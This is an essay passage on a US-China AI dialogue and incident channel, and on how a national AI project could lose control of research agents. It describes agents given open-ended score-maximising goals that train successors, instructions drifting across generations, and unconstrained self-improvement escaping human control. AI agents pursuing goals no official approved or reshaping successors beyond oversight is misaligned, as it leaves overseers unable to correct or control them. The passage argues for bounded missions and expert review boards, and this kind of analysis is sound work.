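Rivals who might attack each other's data centres need a way to explain accidents. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out the two official texts side by side, which are otherwise almost identical.

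We therefore can't tell from the name whether the two sides will discuss superhuman AI. The agreed task is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither text limits what either country may build. An incident channel is still useful, because if an American agent strayed into a Chinese network, a quick explanation might keep China from treating the accident as an attack. But the channel only helps if governments answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for building a habit of talking before the first emergency.

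### From the programme's mandate to the AI's goal

The Manhattan Project continued after several of its purposes had lapsed, but the bombs it built had no aims and did nothing until somebody armed and dropped them. A national AI project could differ if it used AI agents to do its research, because those agents would need objectives of their own.

The change could happen in small steps. Political leaders order the project to stay ahead of China. Its managers cannot measure that directly, so they use a substitute such as scores on difficult tests. They tell research agents to raise the scores as far as possible, then let them design and train the next generation of models, which do the same for their successors. Eventually agents with an endless task are shaping other agents without any official having decided that they should.

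Errors could also build up. If each generation passed on its instructions correctly 98% of the time and nobody corrected the mistakes, the original instructions would have an 82% chance of surviving ten generations and a 67% chance of surviving twenty. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained self-improvement, as Giella reports.

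A project with a finite mandate, such as one due to close once it had acquired AGI, could still tell its agents to make the next model as capable as possible. The danger comes more from how engineers turn the mandate into tasks than from how politicians word it.

Engineers on a national project can avoid giving AI agents open-ended goals, because research divides easily into bounded missions in which an agent trains a model with a fixed amount of computing power, compares it with the last one, reports the results and stops. Leaders have a strong reason to insist on such limits, since a project that loses control of its AI gives its country no advantage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of their permissions. Such a board could keep the project from giving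 its agents open-ended goals. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

The board would have to say no when a rival seemed close, and each delay would help the rival. If AI capability doubled every month, a rival that skipped a two-month safety test would gain a factor of four. A government might accept the delay if it could see that the rival was also waiting, but the incident channel with China covers accidents, not the pace of research.
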